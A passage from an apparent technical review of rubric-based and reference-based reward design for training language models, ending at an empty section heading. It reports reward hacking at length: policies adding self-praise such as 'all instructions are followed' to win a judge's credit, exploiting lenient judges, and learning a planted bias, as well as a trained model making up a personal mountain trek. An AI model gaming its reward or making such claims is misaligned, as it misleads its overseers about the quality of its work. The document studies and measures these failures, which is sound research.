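In the idealized theory behind the method, training makes the expert answers as probable as possible, as in SFT, except that the policy can reason before it answers. The references would then fully determine the result of training. In practice, the critic determines the rewards during training, and it can use any difference between the policy's answers and the experts'. If the experts always write "5 mg" with a space and the policy writes "5mg", the critic can tell them apart without checking the dose. The policy then earns reward by adding the space, and the critic has to find another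 difference.

An auditor who reads the references can look for such habits, but can't know which of them the critic is using at a given moment. The reasoning the critic writes before each verdict offers some clues. A better test is to remove one difference at a time from pairs taken at different stages of training and see whether the critic can still pick out the expert's answer. That requires saved copies of the shared model from those stages, because the critic that set the early rewards no longer exists by the end of the run.

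## Turning references into written scoring criteria

A reference doesn't show which of its parts matter. Someone who reads "The dose is 5 mg twice a day" has to guess how much weight a judge will give to the number, the frequency or the brevity. A rubric lists what to score and how many points each item is worth. In this example, a developer might award five points for the correct dose and three for a warning about drowsiness, and deduct four for any false statement. An auditor can then see what the developer wanted and roughly how much each part should count. How closely training follows the rubric depends on who wrote it, how a judge applies it and how the verdicts are combined into one score.

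### From verdicts to a reward

Usually the judge checks the answer against one criterion at a time and returns yes or no, and a program adds up the weights. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, word each fault as something to avoid, so that every weight is positive, and divide by the total:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. In the medicine rubric, "any false statement, −4" becomes "no false statement, +4", and the weights add up to 12. Suppose that the medicine is in fact dangerous with alcohol:

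| Answer | Dose (5) | Warning (3) | No falsehood (4) | Reward | Reward without the third criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take 5 mg twice a day. It may make you drowsy, but it is safe with alcohol." | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8/12 | 8/8 |
| "Take 5 mg twice a day." | 5 | 0 | 4 | 9/12 | 5/8 |

The short, true answer scores slightly higher. If the developer deletes the third criterion, training favours the answer with the dangerous falsehood instead, even though both remaining criteria are sensible.

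Another common formula, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sets out, keeps the negative weights, divides by the positive ones only, and clips the result to between 0 and 1:

$$r(x,y) = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_{i} w_i\, s_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the answer does what criterion $i$ describes, good or bad. The two answers now score 4/8 and 5/8. Apart from the clipping, this is the first formula stretched and shifted, so GRPO would compute the same advantages from either. Clipping makes a difference for bad answers. An answer with the wrong dose and a drowsiness warning earns 3 − 4 = −1, which becomes 0, the same as an answer with the wrong dose and no warning. Under the first formula they would score 3/12 and 0, so the policy could learn to add the warning before it had learned the dose.

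Having two conventions also makes mistakes more likely. In Gunjal and colleagues' published examples, one medical criterion with a weight of −1 describes a fault ("Does not mention the risks" of treating too fast), while a science criterion with the same weight describes the absence of a fault (the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something). If a judge takes both literally, any single rule for handling the sign will score one of them backwards. Gunjal and colleagues state that they word such criteria positively in their experiments, but the medical example is not worded that way. A reader can find this problem by comparing the two criteria, whereas a similar error inside a preference model would be invisible.

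Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. They compare it with implicit aggregation, which doesn't specify how much each criterion counts. The judge reads all the criteria, with labels such as "essential" and "optional", and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

### Who writes the criteria

Rewarding a model for meeting written standards is an older idea than prompt-specific rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method, in which one fixed set of principles guides training on every prompt. A short constitution takes minutes to read, but a principle such as "be accurate" leaves the judge to work out what is accurate about a particular medicine. Gunjal and colleagues found that scoring every answer on the same four qualities (correct, complete, concise and useful) did worse than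 writing criteria for each prompt.

Experts write the most trusted criteria. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, an OpenAI test of 5,000 medical conversations. Few developers can pay for that at the scale of training, so models write most of the rubrics used to train policies. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, write them for about 20,000 science questions. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria each. Each model was given the question and a reference answer, with instructions to treat the reference as ideal but not necessarily exhaustive.

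One of the medical questions is about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the recommended starting dose is about 150 mEq because correcting too fast is risky. The rubric has separate criteria for using the right formula, recommending about 150 mEq, and explaining why the first dose is only partial. This makes it clear that 150 mEq is the recommendation and that the reason for it counts too. Any mistake in the reference also carries over into the rubric, so if 150 mEq were wrong, an essential criterion would require the wrong dose.

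In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scaled this up to about 110,000 rubrics, with more than 30 criteria per prompt in medicine and writing. Different models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, first write criteria from the prompt, a reference and general principles of rubric design. A model then merges their lists for each prompt. Finally, a model compares two excellent answers and writes stricter criteria to separate them, because criteria that every answer meets have no effect under GRPO.

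Each stage helped. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 60.9 on HealthBench after training on rubrics that one model wrote without a reference or principles. Adding a reference and principles raised the score to 63.8, merging rubrics raised it to 65.0, and the stricter criteria raised it to 66.2. Fine-tuning on high-scoring answers beforehand brought it to 69.3, above the 67.2 that OpenAI reported for the much larger GPT-5.

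Scoring criteria can also come from sources other than references. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues derived rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. To score answers, their judge uses supporting material that the policy never sees.

Model-written criteria can still miss much of what a good answer needs. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers in which the worse one often looks better, for example because it is longer or more confident. Human annotators wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer reconciled their versions. Judges that wrote their own rubrics picked the better answer about 58% of the time at best. Giving judges the human rubrics instead raised accuracy by about 27 points. The models handled explicit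 instructions well but overlooked implied ones, such as the need for rest stops on a walking tour for elderly people.

This seems to conflict with a result from Gunjal and colleagues, who found that a policy trained on model-written rubrics did about as well as one trained on physicians' rubrics. But their rubric writer had a reference, while the models in *RubricBench* had only the request. A good reference probably supplies much of what a model would otherwise leave out. Human review still changes the rubric, though. In *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, a rubric that people had revised was generally stricter than those that three models wrote for the same tasks.

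### What training on rubrics achieved

For that comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. All the rubric rewards in the table use implicit aggregation.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge with neither reference nor rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge with the reference | 31.7% |
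| Rubric by a model without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with the reference | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference adds 7.8 points to its unaided result, and giving it a rubric written without a reference adds 8.1. A rubric written from the reference adds 12.0, less than the other two gains combined, so references and criteria supply some of the same information. Even the weakest rubric beats the judge with a reference, but only by 0.3 points, though the paper describes it as significantly better. Another of the paper's tables reports 37.2% for what looks like the same set-up as the last row, so a gap of about a point means little.

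The reference also mattered more than the choice of rubric writer. Without references, rubrics by six models led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%. When o3-mini wrote its rubrics with the reference, the score rose from 32.4% to 35.9%.

In the main experiment, on the 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, the best rubric method outperformed the unaided judge by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Gunjal and colleagues reported the same figures at ICLR 2026. These are relative improvements, so the gains in percentage points are smaller. GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the larger gain may come from learning what this judge accepts. The GPQA gain is more reliable evidence because those questions have an answer key.

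Rubrics might also make a small judge good enough, which would help an outsider who wants to recompute scores cheaply. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with four judges, with and without rubrics:

| Judge | With rubric | Without rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 26.7% | 22.0% |

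The smallest judge gained the most, while the 14-billion-parameter judge hardly gained at all. The paper argues that rubrics make results more consistent across judges, but the gap between the best and worst judge shrinks only from 3.4 points to 2.9. Li and colleagues found that size still matters when a judge checks each criterion. On 940 criteria, a judge with 7 billion parameters agreed moderately with people (a Cohen's kappa of 0.58), while judges with 30 billion or more reached 0.74 to 0.80. The policy they trained with the 7-billion-parameter judge scored 60.3 on HealthBench, compared with 66.2 for the policy trained with a 120-billion-parameter judge.

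### Checklists compared with preference models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, compared written criteria directly with preference models. They built checklists for 130,000 real requests to chatbots, using bad answers as well as good ones. Four Qwen models, the smallest with half a billion parameters, answered each request. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then read the answers, listed the ways an answer could fail, and turned these into yes-or-no questions with weights from 0 to 100. Training on these checklists produced a better model than training on checklists written from the request alone, which tended to repeat the request's wording. On FollowBench, a test of following detailed instructions, the first model met every constraint 75.3% of the time and the second 72.8%.

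The same 72-billion-parameter model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on each question 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores to reduce noise. Where a program could check a requirement exactly, such as whether a word appears, they averaged its result with the judge's score. One request was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled mixture of languages, but with one it gave them 95.2 and 0 respectively. The program passed both answers, so in this case the judge's scores made up for a weak program.

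The researchers used the weighted averages to choose pairs for DPO. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant, and repeated the process with two preference models, ArmoRM and a 27-billion-parameter one from the Skywork series:

| Scorer that chose the pairs | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
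| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Skywork | 76.4 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

(Skywork's IFEval figure is the mean of the four scores in the paper, which prints 76.0.)

Only the checklist improved on the starting model in every column. It did best on the first three tests, which measure whether an answer follows specific instructions. Those tests are lists of constraints, so training on checklists closely resembled the tests. On the two tests of general helpfulness, Skywork did better, by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval. The paper's title is therefore too broad, because the results show only that checklists beat preference models at teaching a policy to follow detailed instructions.

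The checklist scores were also worse at predicting which of two answers people prefer. On the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of this, they picked the better answer 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. The researchers warn that their method is no substitute for safety training. A checklist drawn from a harmful request would often omit the need to refuse, since a request for help with a crime doesn't include that requirement.

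### What the weights mean

The weight written in a rubric may not be the one used in scoring. In the bicarbonate rubric, the criterion about the risk of overcorrection has a written weight of −1, against 5 for each essential criterion. That makes it about 4% of the total if all weights count as positive. For explicit aggregation, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the written weights with fixed values for each label: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. This raises the criterion's share to 17%, so an auditor who read only the published rubric would underestimate it by a factor of four.

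A summed score also can't make any criterion essential. Under the instructions to the rubric writer, an answer that misses an essential criterion is invalid, but an answer that meets every criterion except the one recommending 150 mEq still scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with vetoes, which cancel the credit for all other criteria when an answer fails a critical one. A veto on false statements would give the first medicine answer 0 instead of 8/12.

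A topic's weight also depends on how many criteria cover it. One question in RubricHub comes from a patient whose foot, some weeks after ankle surgery, turns red when it touches the floor. Of the first nine criteria, five concern the mechanism (blood flow, gravity, healing, muscles and nerves) and are worth 36 points together. The two about telling harmless redness from danger signs are worth 19. Each weight looks reasonable alone, and the danger signs get the maximum of 10, but a good explanation of the cause earns almost twice as many points as good advice on when to seek help. Anyone can find this imbalance by adding up the points for each topic, but few people reading 30 criteria would think to group them.

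The judge changes the weights again. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as the average score the judge gives to answers that meet it, minus the average it gives to those that don't:

$$g_k = \bar{s}_k^{\,\text{met}} - \bar{s}_k^{\,\text{unmet}}$$

where $g_k$ is the gain of criterion $k$ and each $\bar{s}_k$ is the judge's average score, over the answers that really meet the criterion or over those that don't. The criterion's effective weight is $w_k g_k$. Suppose the judge always recognizes a drowsiness warning but is less reliable about the dose, saying yes to 95% of right doses and 35% of wrong ones. The gains are 1 and 0.6, so the effective weights are 3 × 1 and 5 × 0.6, and the warning counts as much as the dose. With yes-or-no verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral judge, Fan and colleagues measured an average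 gain of 0.71, and the gains varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.37.

Equalizing the gains made the rankings worse, even though it seems the obvious repair. Using the judge's raw confidence as the score reduced the share of answer groups ranked in exactly the right order from 75.3% to 70.3%. This is partly because boosting a criterion the judge reads badly also boosts its errors. An auditor could still estimate the gains by having people label a few hundred verdicts, and would learn more from those estimates than from the written weights.

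The weights may matter less than the choice of criteria. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels, their policy's HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. Li and colleagues scored 66.2 without penalties and 63.2 with them, and attribute the difference to the judge's poor accuracy on negative criteria. A developer who follows the benchmark scores could therefore delete the one criterion that penalized the falsehood in the medicine example. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of content, an imbalance that policies can exploit.

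### How far a rubric explains a score

With explicit aggregation, a developer can log every verdict, and an auditor can see that the first medicine answer lost four points for the claim about alcohol. Neither a preference model nor a reference shows this as directly. Scores for each criterion can also reveal that a total is misleading. In Park and Han's *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored Korean essays on 16 criteria. Essays by language models beat students' essays by 18.35 points out of 100, but 44.7% of the gap came from spelling and suitable register. The students' essays had the highest average, or tied for it, on both creativity criteria.

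This account of the score is only as reliable as the judge's verdicts. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for this kind of scoring, describes rubric rewards as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable. An outsider can check that the points add up, but would have to run the judge again to see whether it still marks the claim about alcohol as false.

Implicit aggregation gives up most of this advantage. The criteria remain readable, but the judge returns only a number such as 7, and an auditor can't tell whether the answer lost points for the falsehood or for the style. Unfortunately, it also works better. Gunjal and colleagues got their strongest results with it and found fixed sums brittle, though easier to interpret. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar result. Training on a weighted sum of medical criteria made a policy much worse than the untrained model on separate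 criteria written by physicians. Scoring the same list as a whole recovered nearly 40% of that loss. Two developers could therefore publish identical rubrics but train noticeably different models because they combine the criteria differently.

A developer who wants the better results could still keep some of the explanation by having a judge check each criterion separately on a sample of answers, then using a regression to estimate how much each verdict moves the overall rating. This would give approximate weights, much as Movva and colleagues' method does for preference data, except that the features would come from an existing list.

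Readable criteria can also be too vague to check. Huang and colleagues assembled over 10,000 rubrics written by people, models or both. One rubric, for a plain narrative style, scores answers on "calm acceptance" of fate, on insights that emerge from lived experience, and on avoiding any hint of artificiality. Two careful readers could easily disagree about whether an answer meets these criteria. Huang and colleagues also found that adding more rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains.

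The rubric's text still gives a fair idea of what training on it would produce. To show the effect of such rubrics, Huang and colleagues asked their trained model when in its life it had felt most alive. It described the third day of a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, with aching legs and numb fingers. The model they started from had replied that it doesn't have personal experiences. The rubric rewards lived experience and penalizes sounding like an AI, but has no criterion for whether the story is true.

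## How models game each kind of reward

If a scorer overrates one answer in a hundred, training makes that kind of answer more common. This can happen with any kind of reward, but some make it much easier for an auditor to notice.

### Overoptimizing a preference model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect for preference models. Having people judge thousands of answers throughout a run would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" preference model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimized answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

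They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, the gold score $R$ followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

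where $\alpha$ reflects how fast the gold score rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at 1 when $d$ is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 148 answers. It is back to zero when $d$ is 4, or the best of about 24 million. The proxy score keeps rising the whole way. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

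Larger proxy reward models and more preference data raised the peak gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. A KL penalty worked like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

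Random error alone would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy would then be expected to score 1 point above average on the gold model. Optimization would raise the gold score less than the proxy score, but it would never lower it. A fall means the errors follow some other pattern. For example, they may grow as answers become less like the ones in the training pairs.

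Optimizing a flawed proxy does not always lower true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks answers correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. With other proxies, true quality can drop from the start, or drop and then recover.

Quality can fall in this way even without a separate preference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same curve for methods such as DPO when GPT-4 judged quality, and correcting for length did not remove it. Developers who use a preference model can retrain it on fresh feedback as the policy changes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

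More preference data also has diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the true improvement $\Delta$ in a simplified model:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the limit. Ignoring $p$ and the constants, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the limit by only about 41%.

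Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, and the best gold score the proxies could reach grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm and the plain logarithm fitted about equally well ($R^2$ of 0.992 and 0.990), and both fitted far better than the square root of $M$ (0.803). The researchers selected and reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so the exact law may differ in a real training run.

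An auditor who has only the training log of such a run sees a score that keeps rising. Finding the point where answer quality peaked requires a better scorer or human judges. A falling gold score still doesn't identify the feature the policy is exploiting, so the auditor has to go back to editing answers and testing explanations to find it.

### Answers that praise themselves

Some gaming of rubrics is easy to see in the answers. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), a study of training models to follow instructions, the policy began adding statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge gave it credit for them. The researchers fine-tuned the judge and added two criteria to every rubric, including one requiring the answer to be free of odd artifacts such as long self-evaluations. They report that these changes fully solved the problem.

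*OPD Before RL* (2026) shows how much a model's claims about its own answers can inflate its rubric score. The researchers trained one policy with SFT on answers that a teacher model had written to satisfy the rubrics, then with a rubric reward on science questions. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for references to the rubric or comments on their own correctness, structure or length. When the researchers regraded the flagged answers with the same judge, but told it not to give credit for such claims alone, the policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

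A second policy began with on-policy distillation, in which the teacher guides the student on answers the student has written. The search flagged 1.7% of this policy's answers, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. So the risk of hacking depends partly on what the policy learned before reinforcement learning began, which an auditor can't find out from the rubric. Searching the answers for a few phrases was enough to find the hacking.

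### Measuring undeserved credit

Most undeserved credit is harder to spot than credit won by boasting. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) measured how much of the increase in a model's rubric score a stricter set of judges would accept. The team trained four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and rubrics from RubricHub, two on 12,519 medical prompts and two on 19,806 science prompts. Within each subject, the two runs differed only in the judge used for training.

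The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that also gave the rewards in Gunjal and colleagues' main experiment. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that costs much more to run. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers on the same criteria but was not used in training.

Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and it erred mostly by passing criteria it should have failed. In science it wrongly passed 19.8% of criteria and wrongly failed 4.4%. A policy can gain from wrong passes, while wrong fails only deny it reward it deserved.

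The researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart, using 300 test prompts per subject. Their exploitation rate is the share of newly won credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k\, N_k^{(t)} J_k^{(t)}}{\sum_{k} w_k\, N_k^{(t)}}$$

The sum runs over all criteria for all test prompts, and $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k^{(t)}$ is 1 if the training judge passes the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but not at the previous one. $J_k^{(t)}$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Suppose the judge newly passes the medicine criteria for the right dose (5 points), a drowsiness warning (3) and advice on missed doses (2). The rate is 3/10, or 30%, if the whole panel rejects only the drowsiness verdict, but zero if even one member accepts it.

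| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel considered nearly two-thirds of new credit undeserved. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points, so a more capable policy didn't avoid the problem.

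A rising rate doesn't by itself prove that the policy is getting worse. The rate is a share of new credit, so it also rises when genuine improvements run out. But scores on a separate test, HealthBench, also suggest a decline with the weak judge. That policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. (The paper says this erased 25% of the gain, but its table implies 19%.) With the strong judge, the policy's score reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

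The panel can also be wrong. On about 3,200 medical verdicts by human experts, its members' macro-F1 scores, which average accuracy on passes and fails, ranged from 79.7 to 80.9. The weak judge scored 76.3, so the panel is a convincing check on it. The strong training judge scored 80.2, so when it disagrees with the panel, it is less clear which is right, and some of the 15% to 21% may be the panel's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because the whole panel has to reject a criterion, but that holds only if unanimous rejections are rarely wrong.

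### How the judges went wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 cases of undeserved credit. For each, GPT-5.4 compared the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence about why the training judge was wrong. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three types, which the table illustrates with invented criteria for the medicine.

| Type of failure | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
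|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the criterion is met | 36.0% | Warns of drowsiness and advises against driving | "It may make you drowsy." |
| The judge fills in something the answer leaves out | 34.6% | States that the daily maximum is 10 mg | "Take 5 mg twice a day." |
| The match is too loose | 29.4% | Says not to drink alcohol | "Be careful what you take it with." |

The weak judge gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. An auditor who studied a few hundred errors early in a run would therefore have a good idea of what the later ones look like.

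The most common error, at 32.9% of all cases, was passing a criterion when the answer missed one of several required parts. The judge had been instructed to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part, with an exception for examples after phrases such as "including". Anyone reading the rubric can pick out criteria with an "and" in them, and a developer could split each into two. This precaution would take little work, though the study didn't test it.

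### A warning sign that needs no second judge

Running three leading models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that uses only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sampled ten answers to each question. They then compared how probable the policy found those answers with and without the rubric in front of it. The self-internalization gap is the average difference per token:

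$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(o \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, C)}{|o|}\right]$$

where $x$ is the question, $C$ the rubric and $|o|$ the length of answer $o$ in tokens. The gap is normally negative, because the answers came from the policy with the rubric in its prompt. It gets closer to zero as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric.

Within each run, the gap tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop training. Across the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% in panel score, while stopping at the training judge's peak lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. The gap therefore worked as a guide to when to stop, but using it made only a small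 difference in these runs.

In a check on this measure, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.75 on the medical criteria, by the panel's verdicts, before any training and with the rubric in its prompt. When trained with the weak judge, the same model never scored above about 0.38 without the rubric. It could already meet most of the criteria when it was given them, and training only partly taught it to do so without them.

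An outside auditor would need the policy's probabilities at each checkpoint to compute the gap. The gap is also only useful if following the rubric is good. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing to the end, but the policy had a different problem.

### When the judge is right but the rubric isn't

Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare that policy's answers with those of the untrained model on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Excluding ties, the paper's counts give 86.3% and 82.2%. The same three models reversed their preference without the rubric, so careless judging can't explain the result.

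Their ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Three of the four policies lost more than this one or did so in the same direction, and none beat its starting model overall. Training with the strong judge instead of the weak one cut the overall loss from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. (These figures come from a separate comparison of all four runs.)

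The proposed cause is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge must check, and criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight. Nearly half of the total weight was for specific statements, and the rest of this group covered lists, topics, disclaimers and style. Criteria for correctness or for things to avoid carried 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fitted neither group. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead.

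During training, the share of "include" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When answers to a prompt met more of the "include" criteria, they also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were false showed almost no correlation with meeting those criteria (−0.01), so the policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

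This fits the proposed cause but doesn't establish it, because every policy was trained on rubrics that tilted the same way. The researchers name reweighting the criteria or adding negative ones as the next step. Length might have grown for other reasons, such as the way GRPO averages over tokens. Adding penalties may not be a simple fix, since it lowered the HealthBench score in Li and colleagues' experiments.

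On HealthBench, 22.5% of the weight is on things to avoid, and the trained policy lost only 0.24 points overall without the rubric. The researchers see some support in this result. But this was the same policy, and it had never trained on HealthBench's criteria, so their balance can't have shaped its answers. The smaller loss must come from something else, such as the questions.

The comparison without a rubric also used written standards. The prompt told the panel to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That is a reasonable view of medical advice, but it counts against the kind of answer the policy had learned to write. No human readers took part, so it would be worth asking doctors to choose between the same answers before putting much trust in the 78.4%.

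### Planting a known bias

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly which flaw in the judge a policy is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a flaw of their own. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer on the rubric. A second looks for a single irrelevant feature and returns $b = 1$ if it finds it and 0 if not. The policy's reward is

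$$r = r_{\text{rubric}} + 0.5\, b$$

The researchers know both parts, so they can see when the policy begins to earn the bonus at the expense of the rubric score. They tested four features: particular words, a particular format, phrases that bless the reader, and self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions from HealthBench.

Six of the eight runs led to hacking. The researchers counted hacking as starting at the first step where the bonus had made the two scores diverge and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. The last column gives each policy's score on a benchmark for its subject. The untrained model scored 31.7 on instructions and 42.8 on medicine, and training without a bonus raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4.

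| Task | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Medicine | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

The odds ratio shows whether good answers were more likely than bad ones to contain the feature during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means no connection. Within each task, hacking began later when the ratio was lower. This makes sense under GRPO, which reinforces a feature according to the scores of the answers it appears in. If a feature appears mostly in bad answers, their low scores work against it. There were only six runs, but the measure could be useful to auditors because they could compute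 it for any suspected bias before hacking starts.

Once hacking began, it usually spread fast, with the feature's frequency rising by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. Changing the size of the bonus made little difference to how fast it spread. The format bias spread more slowly. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model to produce each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

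Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage in both subjects, so a late onset does not guarantee safety. A developer who watched only the first 400 steps would have seen nothing wrong in either run.

### Finding the start of hacking from logs

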